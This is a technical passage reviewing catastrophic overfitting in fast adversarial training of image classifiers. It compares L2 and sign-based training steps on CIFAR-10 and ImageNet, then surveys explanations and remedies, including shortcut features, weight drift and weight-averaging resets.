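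Mehouachi and Jabari also tested their adaptive method in a benchmark that gives every method the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, it had 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 37.3% for FGSM training, and took only 2% longer to train. The best one-step method in the benchmark reached 50.1%. Adding a noisy start and a term that keeps the network's outputs consistent raised the adaptive method's accuracy to 49.6%. With the same additions, FGSM training collapsed in one of three runs and the adaptive method in none. Without these additions, the adaptive method collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, and Mehouachi and Jabari advise a larger β for that dataset.

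### The norm or the length

The evidence that L2 training resists collapse can't show whether the direction of the L2 step or its short length prevented the collapse. An L2 budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, while a full sign step of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of 1.74, about fourteen times as long. A sign step of length 0.125 would change each pixel value by only about 0.6/255, and FGSM training is stable at much larger steps, up to about 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments.

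The experiments with fixed p have the same problem. They used ε = 8/255 for every p, measured in the matching Lp norm. As Mehouachi and Jabari themselves show, the longest possible L2 length is then ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), which falls as p does:

| p | Longest L2 length on CIFAR-10 | Share of the full sign step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 13% |
| 16 | 1.05 | 61% |
| 32 | 1.35 | 78% |
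| ∞ (FGSM) | 1.74 | 100% |

FGSM training at 6/255 uses steps with an L2 length of 1.30, between the lengths for p = 16 and p = 32. Mehouachi and Jabari also found the limit of stable training on CIFAR-10 between these two values of p. The match may be partly luck, since the networks and training schedules differed, but it is what one would expect if step length were the main cause of instability. Step length would also explain why low values of p gave so little protection against L∞ attacks of 8/255, because the network never trained on perturbations of that size.

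This affects the ImageNet result too. If the gradient's entries were Gaussian, the adaptive step with β = 0.1 would be slightly less than half as long as the FGSM step at the same ε. At ε = 6/255 it would be about as long as a sign step of 3/255, and FGSM training was still stable at 4/255. A useful control would be to train with sign steps of 3/255 and test at 6/255.

Shorter steps explain the CIFAR-10 results less easily. Mehouachi and Jabari used β = 0.01 in their main comparison, which would shorten each step by only about 6% if the gradient were Gaussian. Training still didn't collapse, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.3%. Either a small change of direction helps, or real gradients are far enough from Gaussian that the steps were shorter than estimated.

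Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues produced catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, when training with L2 steps on images to which they had added artificial patterns. Networks can also lose robustness gradually during L2 training, a separate problem called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that further training of published ImageNet networks raised their error rate under attack from 63.0% to 94.8% with an L2 budget of 128/255, and from 62.7% to 85.5% with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

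On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, FGSM training fails above about 6/255. A sign step of 7/255 has an L2 length of about 1.5. L2 training might become unstable at a similar length, but testing this would require L2 budgets of about 1.5. Stable training at the customary budget of 0.5, a third of that length, wouldn't by itself show that the L2 direction is safer.

Matching the lengths removed most of the difference between L2 and L∞ training in the experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues described earlier. However, they were studying gradient size and vulnerability rather than this collapse.

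*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) adds that the collapse becomes more likely as the step grows, and that images with large gradients are the most prone to it. FGSM and the L2 method both discard the gradient's overall size and move every image by the full budget, so neither shortens the step for these images.

### Other explanations of the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that training collapses because features that withstand an attack are hard to learn, and a collapse lets the network return to easier ones. To test this, they added a simple pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. When the pattern was about as strong as the attack budget, FGSM training collapsed at 4/255 and 6/255, where it is stable on the original images. Much weaker or much stronger patterns didn't have this effect.

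In one run, the network used both the pattern and the original image until about epoch 8. After the collapse, it relied on the pattern alone. A network trained with PGD on the same images kept using both. The same kind of intervention caused the L2 collapse, so the training data can trigger a collapse under either norm. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the suspected cause and kept the training method the same.

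In a related account, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after a collapse, the network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger is the pattern in the training attack, an idea similar to label leaking.

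In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a model's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with a running average of their recent values. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

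Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Minimizing the loss would therefore do almost nothing to reverse the drift. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a many-step attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness dropped, but checks made once per epoch missed this brief warning.

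These accounts are compatible. A network's gradients could become concentrated and change direction as the network drifts towards weights that rely on a shortcut. Mehouachi and Jabari's measurements show that concentration accompanies the collapse, but they don't establish that it comes first. Their plots show the participation ratio rising moderately before it falls.

The proposed remedies are just as varied. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including random noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops, without changing the attack. In Pan's tests, a sign-based method that had collapsed in half of its runs never collapsed with the resets, and it reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually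 drifts too.
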